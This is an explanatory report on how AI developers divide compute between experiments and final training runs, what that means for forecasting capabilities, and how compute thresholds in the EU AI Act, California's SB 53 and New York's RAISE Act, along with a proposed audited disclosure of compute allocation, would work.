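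A forecast that assumed a fixed share of spending for final training runs would have wrongly predicted larger runs. Spending rose 1.8-fold and each dollar bought 49% more operations, so a fixed share implies runs about 2.7 times as large. Combining the true size of the run with an estimate of algorithmic progress would also have given the wrong forecast. If GPT-5 used a ninth of GPT-4.5's compute, even a full year of threefold progress would leave its effective compute at a third of GPT-4.5's, which predicts a worse model.

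GPT-5 was an extreme case of a general pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about 17-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. With a million H100-equivalents, a developer could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. The largest training runs kept growing about fivefold a year but didn't reliably produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, one of the largest, did not clearly outperform its rivals.

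A very large training run also ties up chips that a company could use for other work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You's estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, and probably closer to half, for about three months. Josh You called that "pretty irresponsible" for a company that needed the same chips for customers and experiments.

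Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because the gains available from small amounts of post-training compute would run out. By one estimate, developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. If it starts at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months, and further scaling would then require much more total compute. The forecast is hard to check even now that OpenAI has released GPT-6. As of May 2026, Epoch AI had only limited data on the training compute of closed frontier models released after early 2025.

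Training compute estimates for older models are also weak. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and marks the figure as low-precision. The cluster size and training duration behind the model's cost estimate imply about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 25% utilisation, 2.5 times as much. For some models, such as Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Epoch AI inferred training compute from benchmark scores, so it would be circular to use those figures to test whether training compute predicts benchmark scores. Epoch AI couldn't use this method for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, because part of o1's score comes from extra computation when it answers.

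That extra computation raises measured capability without enlarging any training run, which is another reason training compute can understate progress. It's also not always clear what counts as a model's training compute. If a large model writes the training data for a small one, it's unclear whether the large model's training should count towards the small model's total.

### Counting experiments separately

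A more recent model gives experiments their own place in the chain. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, predict METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that an AI agent completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Their model has two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

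dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

C is the compute for training, E is the compute for experiments and A is algorithmic efficiency. In the second equation, experiments lead to better algorithms. λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If E grows at a constant exponential rate, the growth rate of A eventually settles at λ/β times that rate. An earlier estimate of this ratio for OpenAI is about 0.95, so doubling experiment compute eventually almost doubles algorithmic efficiency.

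Whitfill and colleagues found F by comparing models of different sizes within two open-weight families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in each family were built with the same methods, so differences between them come mainly from compute. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon rose almost in a straight line over four orders of magnitude, with a slope of about 0.45. Ten times the training compute therefore gives about 2.8 times the time horizon. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and two families are a small sample.

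With these numbers, the time horizon is proportional to (C × E^0.95)^0.454. If a company triples its research compute in a year but cuts the share for final runs from 10% to 5%, training compute grows 1.5-fold and experiment compute grows 3.2-fold. The time horizon doubles once the algorithms have caught up with the growth in experiment compute. A forecaster who assumed fixed shares would have predicted a 2.6-fold rise, and one who looked only at training compute, a 20% rise.

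Whitfill and colleagues assume in their forecast that training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate. They argue that the error is small if the two rates are nearly equal, or if the ratio of experiment to training compute is close to λ/β. The second condition would require an almost equal split, but OpenAI's was about nine to one, so the forecast depends on the growth rates being nearly equal.

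That mismatch is also a reason to doubt the equations. They imply that a developer gets the most effective compute by putting about half of its research compute into final runs, and OpenAI is unlikely to have misjudged the best share by a factor of five. Its experiments probably contribute more than the equations account for, for example by producing training data or preparing several later models.

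### How much share is left to take

A developer can also outgrow the chip industry by using a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI illustrates the limit with two leading developers that start with 20% of world compute. Theirs quadruples every year while the world's triples, so their share grows by a third:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. Less than a year later it reaches 100%, and the two can then grow only as fast as the total.

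Recent figures suggest that this could happen sooner. If the world's total slows to growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for newly sold chips, while the two leaders keep quadrupling theirs, the leaders' share doubles in a year and a half and reaches 100% in under three and a half years. The practical limit is lower, because Google, Meta and cloud customers have their own uses for chips, often under long contracts. Leaders can sometimes buy out other users, as Anthropic did with xAI's Colossus 1, but this gets more expensive as fewer chips remain.

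Growth then depends on how quickly the industry can make better chips and more of them. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that the world's total AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027. More efficient chips contribute a factor of 1.35 a year and higher production a factor of 1.65. The forecast implies roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of what the industry had sold by then.

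Production is hard to speed up because larger investments take longer to complete. Epoch AI estimates that a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build, and one costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three years. A new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years, and becomes the constraint when a developer invests about $300 billion. A company that wants to quadruple its compute every year must therefore commit to each step earlier, with less evidence that customers will pay for it.

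Progress need not stop when the leaders can no longer raise their spending. Chips would keep improving, and developers could train new models with the compute they already had. Even if the whole industry's spending went flat, its total compute would keep growing for years, because new chips add to those already in place. If the total had been growing 3.3-fold a year, it would still double in the first year of flat spending, assuming no chips were retired. A developer that rents on a flat budget doesn't build up compute this way. It pays for its whole fleet every year, so its compute grows only as fast as rental prices fall.

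### How long a hundredfold increase takes

A developer needs ln(100) ÷ ln(g) years to multiply its compute by 100, where g is the yearly growth factor. The first column of figures below applies this formula to physical compute. The second adds a threefold yearly gain from algorithms that continues regardless of how fast compute grows. The third assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute, using the ratio of 0.95 from above.

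| Yearly growth in compute | Physical compute | Effective compute, algorithms improve threefold regardless | Effective compute, algorithms depend on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.3 years | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 2.5-fold | 5.0 years | 2.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 1.49-fold (flat spending) | 11.5 years | 3.1 years | 5.9 years |

A forecaster who looks only at physical compute would expect flat spending to delay AI capabilities by more than eight years. The delay is little more than one year if algorithms improve regardless of spending, but about four years if their improvement depends on experiments, because algorithmic efficiency then grows only 1.5-fold a year.

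The growth rate of price-performance matters most when spending is flat. At 40% a year, which is probably closer to what a developer gets when training with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, the hundredfold rise in physical compute takes 13.7 years instead of 11.5. The slower rate would make little difference to a developer that quadruples its compute mainly by spending more.

### What a slowdown would delay

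Whitfill and colleagues apply their model to OpenAI, using a reconstruction of its research compute from 2018 to 2025 and the company's spending projections to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information. They assume that operations per dollar will keep improving at the past rate. Under that assumption, compute keeps growing at about its earlier rate until 2028 and then slows.

In one model, growth in AI agents' time horizon (the length of tasks they can complete) is proportional to growth in compute, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. If compute growth halves, so does growth in the time horizon. Agents that complete month-long tasks 50% of the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and agents that complete them 80% of the time would be delayed by seven years.

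A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them comes after it begins. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone that the old trend would have reached in 2029 arrives in 2030, and one due in 2032 arrives in 2036. The delay also grows if extra compute brings diminishing returns, as the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data may indicate. When the researchers allowed for this, the projected delay in reaching week-long tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

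These dates rest on one company's plans from 2025. OpenAI's compute spending was still on course to triple in 2026, and Anthropic's was growing faster, so a slowdown at OpenAI alone would not necessarily delay the industry's best models. A more basic weakness is that compute and time horizons grew exponentially alongside much else in AI, including staff and investment, so the shared trend alone does not show that compute drove the gains. The comparison within model families supports the link from training compute to time horizon, but it provides no evidence that algorithmic progress would slow if experiments did, and a large part of the predicted delay depends on that assumption.

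Whitfill and colleagues tested a version of their model in which researchers' labour also helps improve algorithms. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. With labour included, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so human researchers would make up for little of the missing compute.

### Whether AI researchers could replace the missing compute

Automated AI researchers might make up for more of it. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that once AI does the research, feedback could overcome diminishing returns and greatly accelerate progress, because better algorithms let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which then find still better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues' main model assumes that labour has no effect, which rules out this feedback.

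Their version with labour gives labour a weight of 0.67 in research and experiment compute a weight of 0.33. As a rough estimate, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to keep the time horizon on its old path. A company could not hire people that fast, but it might sustain that growth for at least a few years with AI agents, if they could do the work of researchers.

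Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to compute times algorithmic efficiency. The growth of algorithmic efficiency, again on a logarithmic scale, becomes

growth of A = 0.95 ÷ (1 − 0.67 × 0.95) × growth of compute ≈ 2.6 × growth of compute

If spending stays flat and operations per dollar grow 49% a year, algorithmic efficiency would grow about 2.8-fold a year, close to its recent pace. A hundredfold rise in effective compute would take 3.2 years instead of 5.9. On these assumptions, automated research offsets most of the slowdown from a spending freeze, and hardware price-performance matters more than before because each gain also lets the same budget run more automated researchers.

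The main objection is that the formula lets a company replace experiments with labour indefinitely. It implies that a thousand times as many researchers sharing the same chips would get about a hundred times as much done, but they might spend most of their time waiting for experimental results. If experiments are a strict bottleneck, extra labour adds almost nothing, and the estimate returns to 5.9 years. AI researchers could ease the bottleneck by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones, but many improvements show up only in large runs, as the experiments on the Transformer suggested.

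AI systems that do research also need chips, so a company that assigns more compute to them has less for experiments, training and customers. A better method also doesn't improve existing models until the company spends compute on training with it. On these estimates, the feedback would fade if compute stopped growing, because doubling algorithmic efficiency would speed up discovery by less than the growing difficulty of finding new methods would slow it down. The feedback would sustain itself only if labour's weight times λ/β exceeded one. That product is 0.64 here. Even if research needed no experiments, it would be 0.95, which is close enough to one that a modest error in the estimate could reverse the conclusion.

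## What the split means for compute thresholds in law

Laws that impose duties based on training compute rely on the same link between compute and capability as the forecasts do. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California and New York set theirs at 10^26. As chips get cheaper, more ordinary models exceed a fixed threshold, while better methods let developers reach a dangerous capability without exceeding it. Moving the threshold either way makes one of these problems worse, so several proposals measure something besides training compute.

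### The lines in force

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The Act classes such a model as a systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce that risk, and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it. An annex to the Commission's guidelines (European Commission, 2025) explains how to count the FLOP. The total covers pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The Commission uses a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP to decide which models are general-purpose.

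The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer. Anyone who develops such a model must publish a short report when releasing it and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

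New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that align the act with California's law. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

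| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Second condition for the main duties | none | revenue above $500 million | revenue above $500 million |
| Way to cover a model below the line | Commission decision | none | none |
| Position in December 2026 | in force | in force | starts 1 January 2027 |

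The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 without rolling back any rules that already applied, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes. The rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, so the 10^25 threshold remained. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, dates the start of enforcement to August 2026. The US Congress has not enacted a threshold of its own. If it does, SB 53 requires California's reviewers to align the state's definition with the federal one as far as the state law's purposes allow.

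### Why lawmakers count training compute

A government that wants to act before a dangerous model is on sale needs something it can measure by then. Training compute can be measured in time because developers have to reserve chips well in advance. According to the EU guidelines, a developer can therefore forecast whether a model will exceed the compute threshold, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the duty to notify may arise before training is complete. SB 53 likewise covers a developer that has started a training run and intends to exceed 10^26 operations.

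A high threshold is also attractive because it spares small developers. The California Legislature says that the law should track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 37,000 H100s for three months at 35% utilisation, and very few start-ups or university groups have access to that many.

Another argument for compute thresholds is that testers can only look for dangers they have thought of. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, warns that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has yet observed in existing ones. Testers can at least use a compute count to decide which models to search hardest.

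In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz expect the biggest spenders on compute to reach dangerous capabilities first, and argue that regulating them can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". They admit exceptions, such as a specialised model that predicts how viral proteins interact with a host, which could help someone build a biological weapon and may need little compute to train. None of the three laws would cover such a model at any threshold, because they apply only to general-purpose models.

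### What it costs to cross a line

The formula for converting FLOP into dollars gives the cost of crossing a compute threshold. An H100 rated at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s does about 1.25 × 10^18 useful operations an hour at 35% utilisation. A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 8 million chip-hours and costs $16 million at $2 an hour, and a run of 10^26 costs about $160 million. These assumptions are favourable, and at 25% utilisation the two runs cost $22 million and $225 million.

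If renters got 49% more computation per dollar every year, then after five years the runs would cost about $2.2 million and $22 million. But renters don't always get the whole gain. When rents rose in 2026, a developer that moved to newer chips might have got only about 15% more computation per dollar. After five years at that rate, the runs would cost $8 million and $80 million. The number of developers a fixed threshold covers therefore depends partly on how much of the gain chip makers and cloud companies keep.

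Arithmetic precision matters too, because the laws count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. At the 8-bit speed that Denain and Wu use, and with the same utilisation and rent, a developer that trains entirely in 8-bit numbers reaches 10^25 FLOP for about $10.5 million. This takes two thirds as many chip-hours as training in 16-bit numbers.

The EU's lower compute thresholds are already cheap to cross. A training run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $160,000, and would cost $22,000 after five years of 49% annual gains. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a third would cost about $5.3 million today and $730,000 after the same five years. The company only has to document its changes, however.

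Even a training run at the highest threshold, 10^26 FLOP, is a small expense for the leading companies. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 would have covered about 60 such runs. Z.ai, a far smaller company, spent $216 million on research compute in a year, enough for 13 runs of 10^25 FLOP.

### False alarms and misses

Cheaper hardware causes a compute threshold to cover models that pose no unusual danger, while better algorithms cause it to miss dangerous ones.

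Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is the first with some dangerous ability. Each year after that, a dollar buys 49% more operations, and better methods cut the compute needed for the same ability to a third.

| Years later | Cost of a 10^26 run | Compute needed for the old ability | Cost of the old ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $160 million | 10^26 | $160 million |
| 1 | $108 million | 3.3 × 10^25 | $36 million |
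| 2 | $72 million | 1.1 × 10^25 | $8 million |
| 3 | $49 million | 3.7 × 10^24 | $1.8 million |
| 5 | $22 million | 4.1 × 10^23 | $90,000 |

Within a year, the compute needed for the ability falls below California's threshold, and soon after the second year it falls below the EU's. By then, California's law covers developers that spend $70 million on a training run, less than half of what the first one cost. A developer with $7 million can build the dangerous model and have no obligations under either US law.

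The timing depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is very uncertain. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, the compute needed for the ability falls from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in 15 months, but if their efficiency only doubles each year, this takes more than three years. Experiments comparing the Transformer with older designs suggest that small developers may also gain less from new methods than large ones, which would delay the point at which the thresholds start to miss models with the ability.

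Something similar has already happened with released models, though they have not necessarily fallen on opposite sides of a legal threshold. A regulator that ranked GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 by training FLOP would probably have scrutinized GPT-4.5 more closely, even though it is the weaker model.

### How many models are above the lines

Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold in the coming months, and that the threshold reflected the technology of 2023 (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). A Tech Jack Solutions blog post, citing Epoch AI's tracking, puts the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at about 12 in late April 2026 and more than 30 on 8 May. Developers can't have released some 18 such models in a couple of weeks, so the lower count probably comes from a narrower definition or an incomplete list. The higher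 count fits better with Bertuzzi's report.

Outsiders can't confidently count the models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. For example, the two estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute fall on either side of that threshold. OpenAI knows the actual figure and can tell whether the law applies, but the public can't check.

The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year. If every developer's runs grow at that pace, a developer whose runs are a tenth as large as the leader's will cross any given compute threshold roughly 17 months after the leader, and one at a hundredth will cross it after not quite three years. A threshold that covers only one or two companies when lawmakers write it could therefore cover most serious developers three years later. Chip supply would not prevent this, since the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 could have carried out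 more than 300 runs of 10^26 FLOP at the same time.

Followers may not keep up that pace, and developers may keep preferring smaller final training runs, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Fewer models would then exceed the thresholds than the arithmetic implies, but the lower count would not be evidence of lower risk.

### What the count leaves out

All three laws count compute for a particular model, so they leave out the compute used for experiments. Experiments take most of the research compute at every developer with published estimates, and they produce the methods that later let developers reach a given ability with less compute. Two companies can release models with equal training counts even though one has ten times the other's research budget, and the one with the larger budget is far more likely to produce the next dangerous ability. What a competitor learns from the leaders' experiments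 doesn't add to its count either.

Distillation raises a similar difficulty, because a developer might train a model with 10^26 FLOP and use its output to train a small one with 10^24. Under the EU guidelines, a smaller version of a larger model inherits the larger model's status (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The US laws are less clear. They add up the compute used for changes to "a preceding foundation model", but a small model trained on a large one's output is not obviously a changed version of it. New York's original act explicitly covered distilled models, but the amended text has no such clause.

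Even the EU rule works best when one company trains both models. A developer that trains on the answers of a competitor's model doesn't know how much compute the competitor used, so it has no figure to count toward its own model's total.

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that rapid growth in inference compute, the computation used to run a model, could undermine thresholds based on training compute. Under the logarithmic formula for quality, if doubling either kind of compute improves answers equally, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can match one trained with 10^26 by using ten times as much computation per answer. A tenfold shift may be too large for the formula, but where it applies the economics are worrying, because someone who needs a single dangerous answer can afford to pay ten times as much for it, even if a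 company with millions of customers can't afford that for every answer.

SB 53 counts compute used for reinforcement learning, including inference, so a developer that moves compute there from pre-training doesn't lower its total.

### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds accept most of this. *Training Compute Thresholds* argues that regulators should use compute as an initial filter to select models for closer examination, and should not base a developer's obligations on it alone. On this view, a threshold succeeds if it catches most of the models worth examining and keeps the number of examinations manageable.

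The AI Act comes close to this design. Crossing 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption, which a developer can contest by showing that its model's capabilities don't pose a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge. Article 51 also lets the Commission designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

The reply is a good answer to the objection about false alarms, because an unnecessary examination is not much of a burden. In California, a developer with less than $500 million in revenue mainly has to publish facts such as a model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, which most companies publish anyway. The EU's duties are heavier, and with tens of models above the threshold, its officials must examine more models or examine each less closely.

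The reply is much weaker when the filter misses a model it should catch. Nobody examines such a model unless someone already suspects it, and the EU's power to designate it depends on the information that reaches the Commission. The California Legislature recognized this gap, finding that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

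### Moving the line

The obvious remedy is to update the threshold. The Commission can do so by delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that doesn't require reopening the AI Act. An internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

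It's less obvious which way the threshold should move. Lawmakers would have to raise it by 49% a year, in step with hardware, to keep the cost of reaching it constant. They would have to cut it to a third every year, in step with algorithms, to keep covering the same level of ability. Starting from 10^25 FLOP, the threshold after five years would be 7.3 × 10^25 in the first case and 4.1 × 10^22 in the second. The lower figure is below the level at which the EU treats a model as general-purpose, and a run of that size would cost about $9,000, so more people could afford one than any regulator could supervise. A rising threshold can keep the list of covered companies short, but governments will eventually be unable to supervise everyone who can produce an old danger, and will have to defend against it instead.

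A relative threshold, such as one covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would rise automatically as runs grow. The number of covered models would grow more slowly than under a fixed threshold, but the models just outside it would improve quickly. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, the effective compute of the best uncovered model rises 15-fold a year. Developers would also find it harder to plan, since a rival's secret training run could change their legal position. Under SB 53, California's reviewers should prefer definitions that a developer can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify, and a relative threshold does badly on both criteria.

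### Testing the model or counting the money

Capability tests are a more direct measure of what lawmakers care about than FLOP counts are. A test can catch a small distilled model that a FLOP count would miss. Article 51 already lets the EU classify a model using benchmarks and other technical tools, and SB 53 requires large developers to define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assess their models against them.

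But a capability test can't be run until the model exists, so it gives less warning than a planned chip order. Its result also depends on how much computation the tester allows for each task. A model that fails with $100 of computing per task may pass in five years, even if the model hasn't changed, because at the present pace $100 will then buy 7.3 times as many operations. Testers therefore have to state the budget and repeat the test as prices fall. Compute thresholds and capability tests work reasonably well together because the thresholds determine early on which models must be tested. Small models can still go untested if no one thinks to test them.

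Lawmakers can also set duties by company size, which New York first measured by compute spending. The original RAISE Act applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Governor Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". The amendments replaced the spending test with the $500 million revenue test, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

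A spending threshold has one clear advantage over a FLOP threshold, which is that companies cross it only by spending more, not because chips improve. But its reach depends heavily on which spending counts. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent well over $100 million on research compute in a year, but only about $30 million of it on final training runs. An annual threshold of $100 million would cover both companies if it counted all research compute, but neither if it counted only final training runs. It would cover OpenAI either way.

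Counting all research compute seems the better way to find companies that could produce new dangerous abilities, because such companies spend most of their money on experiments. It would also cover a developer that has raised billions from investors but has no product yet, which would count as small under a revenue test. Revenue is easier to verify, since companies already report it to tax authorities and shareholders. Neither test helps with cheap copies made later, because a company that stays just under a fixed spending limit still gets about 4.5 times as much effective compute each year as the year before.

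### Publishing the split itself

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (17 November 2026), Dean and Larsen propose directly regulating how a company divides its compute. AI companies would publish an audited account of how they use their chips, and could then slow AI development by moving chips from research to serving customers.

The company would first log every job that runs on its chips, recording the chip-hours, the type of chip, the person responsible and the model or code involved. It would then convert the chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs by purpose. The most important category is capabilities research, which covers training better models, experiments on algorithms and data, generating training data, and the company's own use of AI for any of these. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research.

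Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the shares, an estimate of the error, the conversion rates between chips, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as something other than capabilities research. An outside auditor would verify the account.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the idea with invented figures for a company before and after a slowdown. Before the slowdown, capabilities research takes 66% of compute, including 2% for customer requests that the company later uses in training. Serving other customer requests takes 19%, and the rest goes to misuse monitoring, other research and idle chips. After the slowdown, capabilities research takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%. No company has published a breakdown like this, although Anthropic has proposed that developers disclose how they allocate compute and has released a few figures of its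 own.

This approach would fill the largest gap in the legal thresholds because it covers experiments. A share is also unaffected by chip prices. But if a company's total compute keeps growing, a fixed share restrains research only temporarily. Cutting the share from 66% to 20% reduces research compute by a factor of 3.3. A company whose total compute quadruples every year would regain its earlier level of research compute in about ten months. At 2.5-fold annual growth, it would take 16 months. With a flat budget and chips whose price-performance improves by 49% a year, it would take three years. A lasting slowdown would require a share that keeps shrinking or a limit on the absolute amount of research compute.

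The cost to companies depends on demand. To raise customers' share of its computing from 19% to 51%, a company would have to sell 2.7 times as much. In a shortage, it might do so without cutting prices and earn far more than before. If it had to cut prices to attract the extra use, its revenue would stay the same at a price elasticity of one and fall by about a third at 0.7. In either case, investors who paid for research in the hope of a better model would object.

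A harder objection is that research compute is difficult to separate from other compute. Dean and Larsen concede that they can't define capabilities research crisply and that many cases are borderline. They also think their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to understate their research. With further safeguards, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reports using 20% for research might really be using 26%, which is 30% more than it reports. That is accurate enough to confirm a cut from 66%, but not to detect small differences between competitors.

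The common unit also adds some uncertainty. Suppose a company does its research on GB300s and serves customers with H100s, and the two fleets are equal by 8-bit speed. Counting the GB300s at their 4-bit speed, which is about three times as high, would raise the reported research share from 50% to 75%, so the disclosure should include the conversion rates.

Slower research at the companies that sign up would also give others time to catch up. How much this matters depends on who takes part and how much the others rely on copying them, since companies that mostly copy would slow down too.

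Finally, it's unclear who could impose such a limit in the United States. An earlier proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, suggests that the government could temporarily require companies to use all their compute for inference. A reader replied on the AI Futures Project blog that agencies have only the powers that statutes give them, that no existing statute mentions compute allocation, and that Congress would take too long to pass one that does.

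Disclosure faces a lower legal barrier than a limit. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by including it in the risk plans that SB 53 already requires. The law forbids large developers to make materially false statements about their compliance with those plans, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent that much on compute about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Dean and Larsen therefore want to move the disclosure as soon as possible into financial reports or a dedicated regulation, where companies would face substantial liability for a false figure.
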